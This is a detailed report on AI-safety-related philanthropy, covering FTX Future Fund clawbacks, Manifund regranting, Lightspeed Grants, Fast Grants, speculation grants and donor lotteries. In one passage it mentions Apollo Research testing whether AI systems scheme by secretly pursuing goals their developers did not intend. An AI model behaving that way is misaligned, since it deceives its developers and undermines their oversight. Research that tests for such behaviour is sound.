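The deadline was a relief to most of the others. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, recipients should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A recipient in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local lawyers to recover a small grant. Another recipient, now fairly confident that nobody would ask for the money back, gave it all to global health charities.

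Goodly's case probably concerns a regrant. Goodly received $500,000 on 8 March 2022, during the pilot. That is the same amount as a regrant to Public Editor, its project to label misinformation and reasoning errors in news articles using human feedback and machine learning, but the court did not name the project. Goodly received another $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy.

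Chief Judge Karen Owens mostly denied Goodly's request to throw out the case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 27 February 2026. Goodly had argued that its money came from FTX's foundation, a separate nonprofit that was not itself bankrupt. Owens thought the estate had alleged enough to overcome this argument, because the same insiders controlled FTX and the foundation, and the money had gone from FTX's companies through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. Goodly also argued that the donations it received had no meaningful connection to the fraud. Owens answered that charitable giving had improved Bankman-Fried's image, which could have helped him hide the fraud and attract new investment.

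She dismissed a claim of unjust enrichment because the estate had given no reason to think that Goodly knew of the fraud or had done anything wrong. She allowed thirty days for a request to amend that claim, and the rest of the case went ahead. A judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual claims at this stage, so Goodly could still win. But if the estate's theory is right, it doesn't matter who chose a grant or how well, because any publicized donation could have made Bankman-Fried look good.

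### A hundred grantmakers with one donor

The Future Fund's four named donors were Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, the same four people the estate accuses of misusing customers' deposits. More than 100 regrantors could disagree about which projects were best, and one person's mistake did not have to affect anyone else's grants. But their budgets depended on the same company, so they all lost their funding at the same time.

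A conventional foundation can also depend on a single source of money. Coefficient Giving still gets most of its funding from one couple, and it too would have to break promises if that money disappeared. But the Future Fund's recipients were more exposed, because the fund had asked regrantors to look for new projects and people new to the field, and had discouraged grants to organizations that already had other funders. Someone who has just turned down a job to live on a regrant is less likely than an established nonprofit to have savings or a second donor.

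If the donors had put the full $100 million into an independent charity's account at the start, regrantors could have continued for a while after FTX failed, and fewer promises would have gone unpaid. But creditors could then have demanded that money back too, as they did from Effective Ventures. A second donor with a different source of wealth would have been better protection. A researcher who gets half their salary from each donor loses only that half when one fails, and faces a claim for only half of what they have already spent.

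Some people in the fund's circle had doubts about Bankman-Fried. In comments under the resignation statement, former employees of his trading firm, Alameda Research, described how a group of them left together in 2018. One recalled telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but suspected they had taken it as exaggeration. Habryka wrote that he had warned many people he worked with about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he talked to had expected fraud on this scale. His organization still accepted about $4 million from FTX. He reasoned that this left other funders with more to spend on better things, and he expected FTX's money to come with more freedom.

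Regranting is supposed to use what scattered individuals know. The Future Fund let regrantors act on what they knew about a project, but if they knew something worrying about the donor, they could do little except turn down the job. Another commenter proposed that recipients publish any reservations about a donor when they accept the money. That might have brought some of these doubts together earlier, although several people who had them feared that Bankman-Fried would retaliate.

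Beckstead and colleagues had planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically after the six-month trial, and in June they guessed that the program should continue in some form. But they resigned when FTX collapsed, about six weeks after the trial was due to end, and the review seems never to have appeared. The fund's website has since gone offline, so its grant lists survive only in copies that other people made. The main evidence on the $100 million experiment is therefore an interim report by the people who ran it, written when most of the money was unspent and most of the funded work had barely begun.

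## Manifund's regrantors and public grant marketplace, 2023 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped run the Future Fund's regranting program, took the idea to Manifund in 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed. Manifund then had two people, a new website and a registered charity. It copied the Future Fund's basic arrangement but published almost everything, so outsiders can follow individual grants.

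### From prediction markets to regranting

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In 2022 Manifold set up a charity so that traders could turn their winnings into real donations, and the Future Fund gave the charity $500,000. The FTX estate later sued Manifold to recover $508,000, most of which was probably that grant.

The blogger Scott Alexander then wanted to try impact certificates on a small scale. Chen and Rachel Weinberg built a site for the trial in under two weeks. But once investors had backed the first projects, the two had little to do for six months except wait for results. According to Chen's account, *What happened to impact markets?*, Aschenbrenner asked them during this lull whether they would organize regranting in the Future Fund's style, and he put them in touch with a donor.

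This donor, whom Manifund calls only "D", provided $1.5 million for 2023 and chose five people to distribute it, each with up to about $400,000. They were Aschenbrenner himself, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Manifund wanted a larger group, so it gave 11 more people around $50,000 each to grant, mostly from a grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of the 11 had little or no grantmaking record.

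### How a project gets its money

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund. In 2024 Gavin Leech wanted to update a survey of AI safety research he had co-written the year before. He asked for $8,000 for a basic version, or $17,000 for a fuller one with a polished report for policymakers.

Regrantors make their offers on the proposal's public page and usually add a comment explaining their reasons. Leech soon had $9,000 from Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

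Before paying a grant, Manifund does the legal checks described earlier and looks more closely at any project that the regrantor advises or works on. It generally doesn't let regrantors use grants to pay their own salaries. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Once a grant is approved, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it to a bank. One recipient of a 2023 grant, who had once waited nine months for money promised by another funder, was pleased with how quickly Manifund's arrived.

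Manifund covers some of its costs by asking large donors to add 5%. A donor who wants regrantors to have $100,000 therefore pays $105,000.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy saw Manifund's forum post about Leech's proposal and arranged another $5,000, and other donors on the site gave $12,000. Manifund later wrote that the first regrant had led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest, but by Richardson's figures the other donors gave more than twice as much as Coefficient did. Leech received $26,000 in total, well over his maximum. Nobody produced the polished report, because Open Philanthropy had decided against paying for it, and the surplus went towards the next year's edition. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as its predecessor. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing this, though Nanda was less sure.

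Many grants begin in private, when a regrantor meets someone promising and asks them to post a proposal so that the money can go through the site. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker guessed that regrantors had first found most of the funded projects elsewhere. Manifund's own count for 2023 is lower, with regrantors initiating 16 grants in a year when the site funded 54 projects through grants.

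Donors outside the regranting program can also fund proposals. In 2023 people posted 150 proposals, and about 40 individual donors gave $95,000 in total. The largest donation was $25,000, to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. A plan by the company Lantern Bioworks to prevent tooth decay with modified bacteria reached the top of the technology site Hacker News and raised $40,600 from ten sources. Manifund had hoped that donors would also add to the budgets of regrantors whose choices they admired, but few did. Its staff also had to screen a steady stream of proposals that seemed unlikely to do much good.

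The marketplace has kept growing. Manifund now lists 295 projects under technical AI safety and 222 under AI governance, with some projects listed under both.

### EA Community Choice

In August 2024 Manifund let several hundred people in the effective altruism movement choose which projects to fund. In *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024), Chen argued that a few central grantmakers were missing local knowledge about which projects had helped people in the movement. An anonymous donor had supplied $200,000, and Manifund split the first $100,000 among participants, who could give it to any project in the round. Each person got $100, plus another $100 for each of seven criteria they met, such as running a local group, working full-time at an effective altruist organization or already having a Manifund account.

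Manifund divided the other $100,000 using a formula called quadratic funding, which favors projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total. If one project gets $400 from a single person and another gets $100 from each of four people, the first scores 20 squared, or 400, and the second scores (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) squared, or 1,600. The second project therefore gets four times as much matching money, although both raised the same amount.

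According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, 340 people took part in the initiative and 79 projects were entered. The money ran out before one participant's partner could claim any, so the two spent a couple of evenings deciding together how to use his $600. He published their notes on most of the projects in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, where other donors could use them.

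The formula favors projects that many participants already know. 80,000 Hours, a long-established careers charity, received $2,566 in matching funds, about twice the average, while a project to test public messages about AI risk received $96. Regranting is supposed to help little-known people, who would do badly in a vote like this. Participants could also fund projects they worked on if they disclosed it. Four colleagues who each gave $100 to their shared project would have earned it the same matching funds as four strangers who each gave the same amount.

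The anonymous donor worried some readers, who had seen what happened to FTX's recipients less than two years earlier. Patrick Gruban pointed out that anyone who took the money was trusting Manifund to have vetted its source. He also read Manifund's published internal notes and found an apparent shortfall of $42,789 at one point, an admission that Manifund pooled all its money and tracked it loosely, and no sign of independent board oversight. Another reader, Jason, replied that these weaknesses mattered more to Manifund's donors than to a group hoping for a few thousand dollars, since a bankruptcy estate would be unlikely to sue over so little. Nanda said he knew who the regranting program's main donor was and saw no red flags, although that donor may not have been the anonymous one.

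### Three rounds of regranting

By mid-2026 regrantors had given about $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The Future Fund's regrantors had committed six times as much in less than four months.

In 2023, 16 regrantors started with about $1.8 million in total and, after some top-ups, gave away roughly $1.9 million. Most of the five with large budgets were too busy to look for projects, and Manifund concluded that $400,000 was not enough to make them find the time. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants. Aschenbrenner used his whole $400,000 to pay for computing for one set of projects, run by junior researchers under Ethan Perez of Anthropic. He gave half at first and the rest two months later, after seeing some progress.

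Manifund, like the Future Fund, gave regrantors budgets that expired, and much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent in December. Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave then recommended so many grants in the last weeks of the year that Manifund ran out of money and refused two it would otherwise have approved. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared at the end of the year.

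Subtracting the other rounds from the total leaves about $1.2 million for 2024 and the first months of 2025. Nearly half of that appears to have gone to three grants that Richardson later called poor fits for the program: $200,000 for Epoch AI's test, $250,000 for Hendrycks's own publication, and $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were too inexperienced to grow so quickly. Gleave disagreed, saying that very few AI policy groups in the EU had gained any influence and that SaferAI could not accept money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field.

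Chen noticed that all three were grants of at least $100,000 from one very busy person to an organization that already had other funders. For 2025 Manifund therefore recruited more regrantors and gave each a smaller starting budget of around $100,000. Manifund said the aim was to seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. By its count, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million between April 2025 and June 2026, almost the whole budget.

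### Where the 2025 money went

The grant sizes suggest the change worked. The median was about $6,500 and the average $13,600. Of the 146 grants, 86 were between $5,000 and $50,000, 54 were smaller and only six were larger.

The smallest grants covered expenses that a foundation would struggle to process, such as $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference. Others were meant to show interest and attract other donors. Chen made 30 grants averaging about $3,000, and he called his $3,000 grant to a film project a small initial offer. Kidd made the most grants, 38, but they totaled only about $215,000.

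The money was more concentrated. Nanda gave about $450,000 and Becker about $351,000, together 40% of the total. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 have no grants on its list. One of them, Aidan O'Gara, was already a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy. Manifund had made an exception to invite him, partly because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000 and a regranting budget would let him make smaller ones.

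The six grants above $50,000 came to $645,000, about a third of the $2.0 million total. Funding was much less concentrated than in the Future Fund's program, where 11 of the 168 grants made up about three-quarters of the money. But several regrantors often backed the same project, and the eight largest projects received $1.1 million.

| Project | From regrantors | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | Established organization |
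| Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | Early-stage group |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue | $135,000 | Established organization |
| Apart Research, which runs research contests | $115,000 | Established organization |
| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | New project |
| AI Digest, interactive demonstrations of what AI can do | $97,000 | Established project |
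| Research on how AI systems might coordinate without communicating | $80,000 | Small research team |
| A blogging fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk* | $70,000 | New program |

The four established recipients in this table received $712,000, more than a third of everything regrantors gave that year. Some of it came in grants small enough to look like seed funding. Habryka's Lightcone, which had once taken about $4 million from FTX alone, received its $135,000 in four grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Excluding those four recipients, grants of $5,000 to $50,000 add up to about $930,000, a little under half of the year's total. Even some of that went to well-known groups, such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

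Manifund had advised regrantors that an organization which had already raised $1 million was probably known to other funders. Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, who supported Lightcone as regrantors, both responded that the usual funders were reluctant or unable to support it. If they are right, their money filled a real gap, but finding Lightcone took no special knowledge, because LessWrong readers already knew of it.

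Forethought is a similar case. Nanda asked it to apply and gave it $200,000, the largest grant of the cycle. Perez added $100,000 and said its work had opened up new areas of research for him and his collaborators. Both were recommending an organization whose work they already used, whereas Manifund had told donors that regranting would find projects nobody else had noticed. Even so, a donor might well want to know that a leading researcher finds Forethought so useful.

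Lyptus is closer to what Manifund had in mind. Becker's account page, Manifund's *Joel Becker*, lists an initial $100,000 for this cycle and top-ups that brought it to $350,000. His first grants were between $7,500 and $32,000. In January 2026 he gave two of around $40,000, and in April he gave Lyptus $150,000. He may have been running out of small projects he liked. But Lyptus is also the kind of new organization his 2023 budget had been too small to support, and he could fund it only because Manifund had given him more money.

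### What became of the early grants

Manifund described six early successes when it began raising money for 2026. It had picked them partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank its grants in hindsight. Timaeus was first on the list, and regrantors did rather different things in the other five.

One of the smallest grants went to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness. In 2023 he thought there was a real chance that AI systems would become conscious soon. He had ideas for experiments that needed little more than a desk and access to a company's models, but he wasn't sure he should ask for them. Becker thought his hesitation was absurd and gave him $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Eleos carried out the first officially commissioned welfare assessments of an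 advanced AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He was already a leading expert on the subject and might have succeeded without it, but he would not have asked for the money if Becker hadn't prompted him.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when it received its first outside funding, about $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger between September 2023 and August 2024. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided the subject because they knew little about China and feared the politics. The money let ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it, and its subscribers nearly doubled to 51,000 by 2025. It now has five full-time staff and money from larger funders, including Coefficient Giving.

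Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game about interpretability. Its first funding was $2,500 from Chen in July 2023, and it later became a set of research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Also in July 2023, Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who already maintained a leading research tool and had a strong recommendation from Nanda. Bloom had been working independently for six months, and the grant paid for another six months. He went on to work with Neuronpedia and release a popular software library for interpretability, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

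The two larger grants have less to do with discovering people. In January 2024 Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants to write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The resulting benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), became a standard test of methods for making an AI model "unlearn" such knowledge. However, Hendrycks compared the grant to the disputed one for his own publication.

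Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave $335,000 to Apollo Research in late 2023. Apollo tests whether AI systems scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It has since grown from eight people to about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. But Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the regrantors contributed, and Manifund admits this makes the grant less exciting.

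The best evidence that regrantors find things others miss comes from grants of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars, the sizes Manifund now recommends. We can't tell from these examples how often such grants work, because Manifund chose them for their success. Two of Becker's eight grants from 2023 are on its list. The others may have done well too, but one recipient, The Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, had not yet collected its $2,500 when he wrote his review.

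Manifund has published much less about unsuccessful grants, and it may not know about many of them. In its review of 2023, it said that regrantors and recipients had little contact after a grant was made, and that Manifund offered no further support. Manifund hears about successful projects because they tend to attract other funders and some press, but it would learn that a student's project had failed quietly only if somebody followed up.

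### Plans for 2026

Manifund wants to raise between $2 million and $5 million for its 2026 program. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and keep the rest for top-ups. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million in reserve.

In a separate post, Manifund names 34 people it would like as regrantors and suggests giving each $50,000 if it raises the $2 million. Small budgets would let Manifund draw on more people's leads, and Long's grant shows that a good grant can be small. But a regrantor with $50,000 could not have funded Lyptus. The list also includes Long, Schneider, Bloom and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who would go from receiving grants to making them.

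The other change is that Manifund wants some regrantors to use their own money. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and in the 2025 cycle Nanda and Perez alone gave away $560,000 of other people's donations. Employees of AI companies often owned valuable shares that they could not easily sell. Some can now sell them, and Manifund would like them to pay for part of their own budgets. It has already tried this with a program of very small grants run by the AI researcher Leo Gao.

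Wealthy Americans often give through a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and pays charities later. Most of these funds pay only established charities, so they can't easily support a student or a group that has not yet registered as a charity. Manifund can act as the fiscal sponsor for these recipients.

Manifund can also lend or invest. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI safety fund AISTOF, has used it to invest in the companies Equistamp ($400,000) and Seldon ($350,000), and to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. If a loan is repaid or an investment pays off, the proceeds generally return to the regrantor's Manifund account for reuse.

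Regrantors who pay with their own money no longer have to justify their choices to a donor like D, which removes one conflict of interest, but the conflict involving their employer remains. Five of the six people on Manifund's list of AI company employees work at Anthropic. Hume and Hubinger both supported MATS in 2023, and Manifund said they were willing to pay for the talent it brought to their company and field. An employee could also fund a group that tests the employer's models, and the group might then hesitate to publish results that embarrass the employer. Manifund publishes each grant with the regrantor's name, so readers can at least see who paid.

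## Lightspeed Grants and other fast funding rounds

A Manifund regrantor can get money to someone within days, but has to notice them first. In a fast funding round, anyone can apply, and the organizers try to shorten the time between application and payment. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, held one called Lightspeed Grants in the summer of 2023. It distributed about $10 million, and Lightcone did not run it again.

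### Slow answers and late answers

JJ Hepburn closed AI Safety Support, which helped people start careers in the field, largely because he didn't want to apply for money again. He argues that applicants need certainty more than speed. In his view, waiting 35 days for an answer you expected in 30 is worse than waiting 85 days for one you expected in 90.

If a funder promises an answer on day 90, a researcher with four months of savings can work until then and still have a month to look for a job. If the funder usually answers within a month but hasn't replied by day 50, the researcher has to guess whether to keep waiting, take other work or follow up again.

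This helps explain why applicants complained about the Long-Term Future Fund even though it was quick by the usual measure, with a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal 2023). Half of its applicants waited longer, some much longer, and they couldn't tell from the median when to start worrying. Hepburn compares this to a taxi app that shows the average wait worldwide instead of where your driver is.

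Long waits also force people to reapply early. A researcher on a one-year grant who expects the next decision to take five months has to apply in month seven, with about half a year of results to show. Hepburn heard from several grantees who found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again, and some left the field. They contacted him after he announced he was closing his organization, so they are hardly a typical sample, but funders rarely hear from such people.

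He would like funders to hold fixed rounds and promise a decision date they can easily meet. Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund replied that some of its most valuable grants had needed an answer very quickly. Applications also vary in how long they take to assess, so a single deadline delays the easy ones and leads to rejections of good ones that need more time. A round can avoid some of these problems by letting a few people pay urgent applicants before it ends. Lightspeed did this, and also used a short application form and a fixed date.

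### The rules of the 2023 round

Lightspeed opened in early June 2023 with $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Hack Club, a nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor for those who needed one. The form was meant to take one or two hours, and Lightcone held weekly video calls for people who might otherwise put off the form or fret over it.

Applications closed on 6 July, and decisions were due around the start of August, within 60 days of the round opening. Applicants who couldn't wait could ask for a venture grant and hear back within 14 days. One reader thought the round was too slow to be called "Lightspeed".

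To assess the applications, Lightcone and the funders chose five evaluators for their general reasoning and for how many applicants and referees they knew. Funders could read the applications themselves, decide how much money each evaluator should direct, and change the amount or withdraw after seeing the evaluations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors made the venture grants from their existing budgets. Lightspeed's evaluators would later judge each grant, and Lightcone would raise or lower the grantor's budget accordingly.

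### Dividing the money

Each evaluator used a graphical tool to estimate how much good a project's first dollars would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. A computer then allocated each evaluator's budget as if nobody else were taking part, starting with the dollars that evaluator valued most.

Evaluators often want to fund the same project. If four of them each allocate $1,000 to it, the project receives only $1,000, so each pays $250 and gets $750 back. The computer spends the refunds on whatever each evaluator would fund next, and repeats this until the refunds are zero or very small.

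Suppose each of the four started with only $1,000:

| Pass | Money available | What they choose | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 each | All four give $1,000 to project A | $750 each |
| 2 | $750 each | Two give $750 to B, one gives $750 to C, one gives $750 to D | $375 to each of B's two backers |
| 3 | $375 each for two evaluators | One gives $375 to E, the other gives $375 to F | None |

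The $4,000 ends up supporting six projects. Project A receives $1,000, B, C and D receive $750 each, and E and F receive $375 each. Without the refunds, all $4,000 would have gone to a project that needed $1,000.

As on Lightcone Commons, an evaluator can still gain by leaving a good project to the others. If one of the four had left A out, the other three would have paid about $333 each and A would still have received its $1,000. The evaluator who left it out would have had an extra $250 for other projects.

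C received $750 because one evaluator wanted to fund it, regardless of what the other three thought. The rule therefore allows both unusual bets and individual mistakes, as regranting does.

### Who got the money, and when

About 600 applicants requested roughly $150 million in total, or $350 million if each received the most they could use. The original $5 million would have covered about 3% of the lower figure. More than 200 applicants to the main round were also open to a venture grant.

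More money arrived during the process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 95 projects for which Lightspeed recommended a total of $9.62 million, with about $5.7 million in the first batch and nearly $4 million in the second. The second batch included 27 projects that had received nothing in the first, which fits Habryka's recollection that the extra money let him reverse some rejections. About $450,000 of the total made no difference to the recipients, because speculation grantors had already given them at least that much.

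Half the grants were under $55,000, but the 17 above $200,000 accounted for more than half the money. The largest went to Orthogonal, a small alignment research group ($493,000); FAR.AI ($473,000); a project on AI safety litigation ($404,000); and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities ($402,000). Smaller grants included $2,200 for a podcast about AI risk and $20,000 for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Some grants had little to do with AI, including $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition and $72,000 for Lantern Bioworks' tooth bacteria.

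Lightspeed often found the same people as Manifund's regrantors. It recommended $277,000 for Apollo Research, $29,400 for Timaeus and $52,000 for a study that appears to be Joseph Bloom's. Manifund cites all three as successes of its own program, so neither program deserves full credit for them.

Habryka later recalled that everyone who had asked for a venture grant heard back within two weeks, and that the main decisions came at the deadline or a week or two later. Most rejections went out on time. But one applicant who was quickly approved for a venture grant was still waiting for the money two months later. Another, who wanted to monitor wastewater for disease in places without central sewers, heard nothing for months until Habryka found that the email had bounced.

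The main delay came from the funders. Habryka had allowed a week for them to decide how much to give and which evaluators to trust with it, but Tallinn was busy, and Habryka came to expect it to take about three weeks. He also made some administrative mistakes, so evaluators had to redo part of their work. The refund rule made such delays worse because one missing number could change everyone's grant, so nobody could get a final amount until all the numbers were in.

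Hepburn thought this was an odd method for a round that was supposed to be fast. He still considered Lightspeed very good overall and wanted to see it run again. His main reason for rating it highly was that applicants had a clear date and Lightcone kept them informed when it slipped.

### The cost of giving away $10 million

The five evaluators received $20,000 each. Lightcone's staff spent about eight months of working time on the round, a good part of it Habryka's. In a reply to Hepburn, he valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organization, though he drew no salary. He estimated that Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to run such rounds again. That is 5% of what the 2023 round distributed, which does not seem excessive for assessing 600 applications.

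But nobody was paying it. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would fund only the LessWrong work. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) largely supports this account. It records a two-year grant of $2.96 million from October 2023. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The FTX estate was also suing Lightcone to recover past grants, which made it awkward for Lightcone to handle millions of dollars for other people.

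Lightcone Commons can pay its staff from its fees. At the maximum fee of 5%, $10 million in grants would bring in the $500,000 that Habryka said Lightspeed needed.

### Fast Grants and the rounds that followed

The best-known model for fast funding is Fast Grants, started in spring 2020 by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. They had found that leading virologists were waiting for permission to spend existing grants on Covid, and they launched the program about ten days after having the idea. According to the founders' account in Future (2021), the application form took less than 30 minutes and the first decisions took 48 hours. Later rounds took two weeks. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, typically took 200 to 600 days.

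Fast Grants raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, with overhead costs below 3%. Its 20 reviewers, most of them early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing more than 6,000 applications, a combined four to eight minutes per application. At least three people reviewed every funded project, but they did not have to agree.

Fast Grants reviewers could work this fast partly because the founders accepted only scientists who were already running their own research and working on Covid. Universities had checked these scientists' competence years earlier, so the reviewers mostly had to judge the project. Lightspeed had to assess students, independent researchers and new groups that no institution had vetted. Much of Fast Grants' money went to people at the most prestigious universities, although its founders had expected to help scientists elsewhere.

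In a survey by the founders of Fast Grants, 64% of recipients said the work would not have happened without the grant. The founders doubted this, because many recipients would probably have found money eventually, and guessed that the grants had sped up some important work by about six months. Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, quotes Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science and thinks people have tried to improve science with good ideas and intentions but without good evidence on whether their efforts worked.

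In late 2023, OpenAI borrowed the name for *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner, who had worked on both earlier regranting programs, as its first contributor. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

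OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the closing date, which is about the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time. Recipients had to publish their results and send OpenAI a brief email every quarter. But OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had chosen the recipients, in May 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Many recipients were probably still working on their grants at the time.

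| Program | Form | Time to a decision | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, 2020 | Under 30 minutes | 48 hours, later two weeks | Over $50 million |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | One to two hours | 60 days, or 14 for venture grants | About $10 million |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Short | Four weeks after closing | $10 million |
| Speculation grants | Full application to the main round | One week at the fastest, with no deadline | About $20 million in budgets in 2025 |

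### Speculation grants

The speculation grants that Lightspeed relied on have outlasted it. They began in 2022 with about 20 volunteer "speculators" and $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 there were about 40 speculators, and all their grant money came from Tallinn.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* uses a fictional example to explain how speculators' budgets rise and fall. Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute. In the next main round, the panel judges that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much good as the round's best one. Tallinn has set aside enough to return three times the value of all such grants, so Alice gets $99,000 back, which brings her budget to $249,000.

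At that rate, Alice would gain from any grant the panel valued at more than about $16,700, a third of what she spent. At a less generous rate, more of her mistakes would shrink her budget. At either rate, she can fund projects the panel will dislike, but she will have less to spend next time, so the surest way to get a bigger budget is to predict what the panel will like. The Future Fund's pay for regrantors had the same problem.

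Speculators have since become gatekeepers of the main round as well. In 2026 an applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place, and over 95% of the applications that panels evaluated in past rounds had one. An applicant who can't interest any speculator will probably not reach the panel, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives rejected applicants no feedback.

Speculation grant recipients usually get their money within a month of approval, compared with six to eight months for the main round. Applicants can apply at any time, but individuals need a fiscal sponsor first. The training organization BlueDot, through its Rapid Grants program, and Leo Gao offer smaller sums. Gao's grants began with ten of $10,000 each. In mid-2026 a new group opened a $1 million round for smaller AI safety projects, with the Manifund regrantors Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch as its first reviewers.

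### How much checking a fast grant gets

The founders of Fast Grants said they tried to find promising projects quickly and did not aim for perfection or fairness. They doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. They may be right about established virologists, whose earlier work is easy to look up. A stranger's first project is harder to judge, and hurried evaluators, like busy regrantors, may fall back on people they know. Lightspeed chose its evaluators partly for their contacts.

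The 2023 figures allow a rough comparison of speculators' quick decisions with more careful ones. Speculators had given $3.7 million to 12 of the listed projects before the main decisions. Seven of the 12 had received more from speculators than Lightspeed's evaluators and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel together then recommended. The excess came to $1.7 million, nearly half of the $3.7 million. MATS, for example, had received $885,000, while the two groups together recommended about $346,000.

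The panel may have liked the project but made a low recommendation because it thought the project had enough money. MATS has since done well, and no panel member used the option to object publicly to any of that round's grants. When a panel would have given less than the speculator did, the fund cannot take the money back and can only reduce what the speculator has to spend later.

Some applicants need quick money more than a quick decision. The applicant who waited two months for a venture grant suggested formal bridge loans, and Habryka offered advances to people whose venture grants were late. A funder could lend a researcher two months of living costs after a brief check, then take longer to decide on the full grant. The funder would risk much less money on a hasty judgment, but a researcher who was turned down would have to repay the loan.

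It's harder to find out whether the fast grants did any good. For 68 of Lightspeed's 95 projects, the public list gives only a name and an amount, with the purpose to be announced later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what recipients do after a grant. When its panel judges a speculation grant a few months later, most of the work may not be done yet, so a speculator can earn a bigger budget from a project that impresses the panel and then achieves nothing.

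## Donor lotteries

Regranting and fast rounds depend on somebody choosing good evaluators. A donor lottery instead picks the decision-maker at random, with each donor's chance of directing the pool proportional to their contribution. Some research funders also use lotteries, but to pick grantees.

### Why pool the money

The charity Giving What We Can, which ran the later lotteries, gives the example of a donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool and gets a 5% chance of directing all of it. On average, the donor directs $5,000, the same amount as by giving alone. This holds for any contribution and pool size, because a donor's chance of winning equals their share of the pool.

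Donor lotteries are useful because they save research time. If choosing well takes 40 hours, twenty donors with $5,000 each would spend 800 hours researching separately, but in a lottery only the winner has to spend 40.

Most of the 20 donors would never do the research on their own, because it would cost more than it was worth. If a donor values their time at $50 an hour, 40 hours of research cost $2,000. If the research makes a donation 20% more effective, it adds $1,000 of value to a $5,000 donation, but $20,000 to a $100,000 pool. After subtracting the cost of the winner's time, the net gain from the pool is $18,000, and a 5% chance of that is worth $900 to each entrant.

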